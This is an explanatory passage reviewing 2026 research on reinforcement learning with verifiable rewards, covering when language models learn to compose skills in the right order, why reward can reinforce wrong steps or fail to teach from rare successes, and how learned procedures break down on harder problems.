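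Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, assume the model already has the separate skills and ask when reward will teach it to use them in the right order. Their main example is long addition, built from many small additions. For each step, they compare the chance of a correct final answer if the model uses a certain skill there with the chance if it doesn't. Training makes the skill more likely at that step if using it raises the chance of a correct answer, and less likely if using it lowers that chance. If the right skill always has a large enough advantage, the model learns the whole procedure in a number of updates that grows as the square of the procedure's length.

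Without that advantage, a model can learn the wrong procedure from reward. Suppose a calculation has two steps, and mistakes in both cancel out. If the model gets the second step right only 20% of the time, a correct first step leads to a correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong first step does so 80% of the time. Reward then trains the model away from the correct first step, and it may end up getting right answers from two wrong steps. If the model started out getting the second step right more than half the time, reward would train it toward the correct first step.

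Real models can also fail to learn from success. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) followed mathematics problems that a model at first solved less than 10% of the time. On many of them, the model occasionally found the correct answer and received the reward, yet hardly improved. Qwen2.5-0.5B showed this pattern on 30% of the hard problems and learned 26%. It made no difference to ensure that one in eight attempts used for training was correct, or to use supervised training on correct solutions. The reasoning behind the correct answers was often incoherent or wrong, so rewarding it gave the model little it could use elsewhere. This qualifies the lesson of HAS, since making success common enough to reward is sometimes not sufficient.

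A model that has learned a sound procedure may not keep using it on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a language model the code of a function on strings of digits and asked for several inputs that would produce a given output. After training with reward, the model solved about 90% of problems at the trained difficulty, and in 85% of cases it worked backwards through the function. On three harder sets it worked backwards less than half the time, and otherwise guessed whole strings one after another, often until it ran out of space. Its accuracy was 6% on functions that change the length of the string.

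Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that have exactly one solution. The new problems were not clearly harder and resembled the test problems less, but the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder test sets and was much more accurate. Pang and Wang attribute this to each step being more certain when only one answer is possible. Guessing may also succeed less often on such problems, because only one string is correct.
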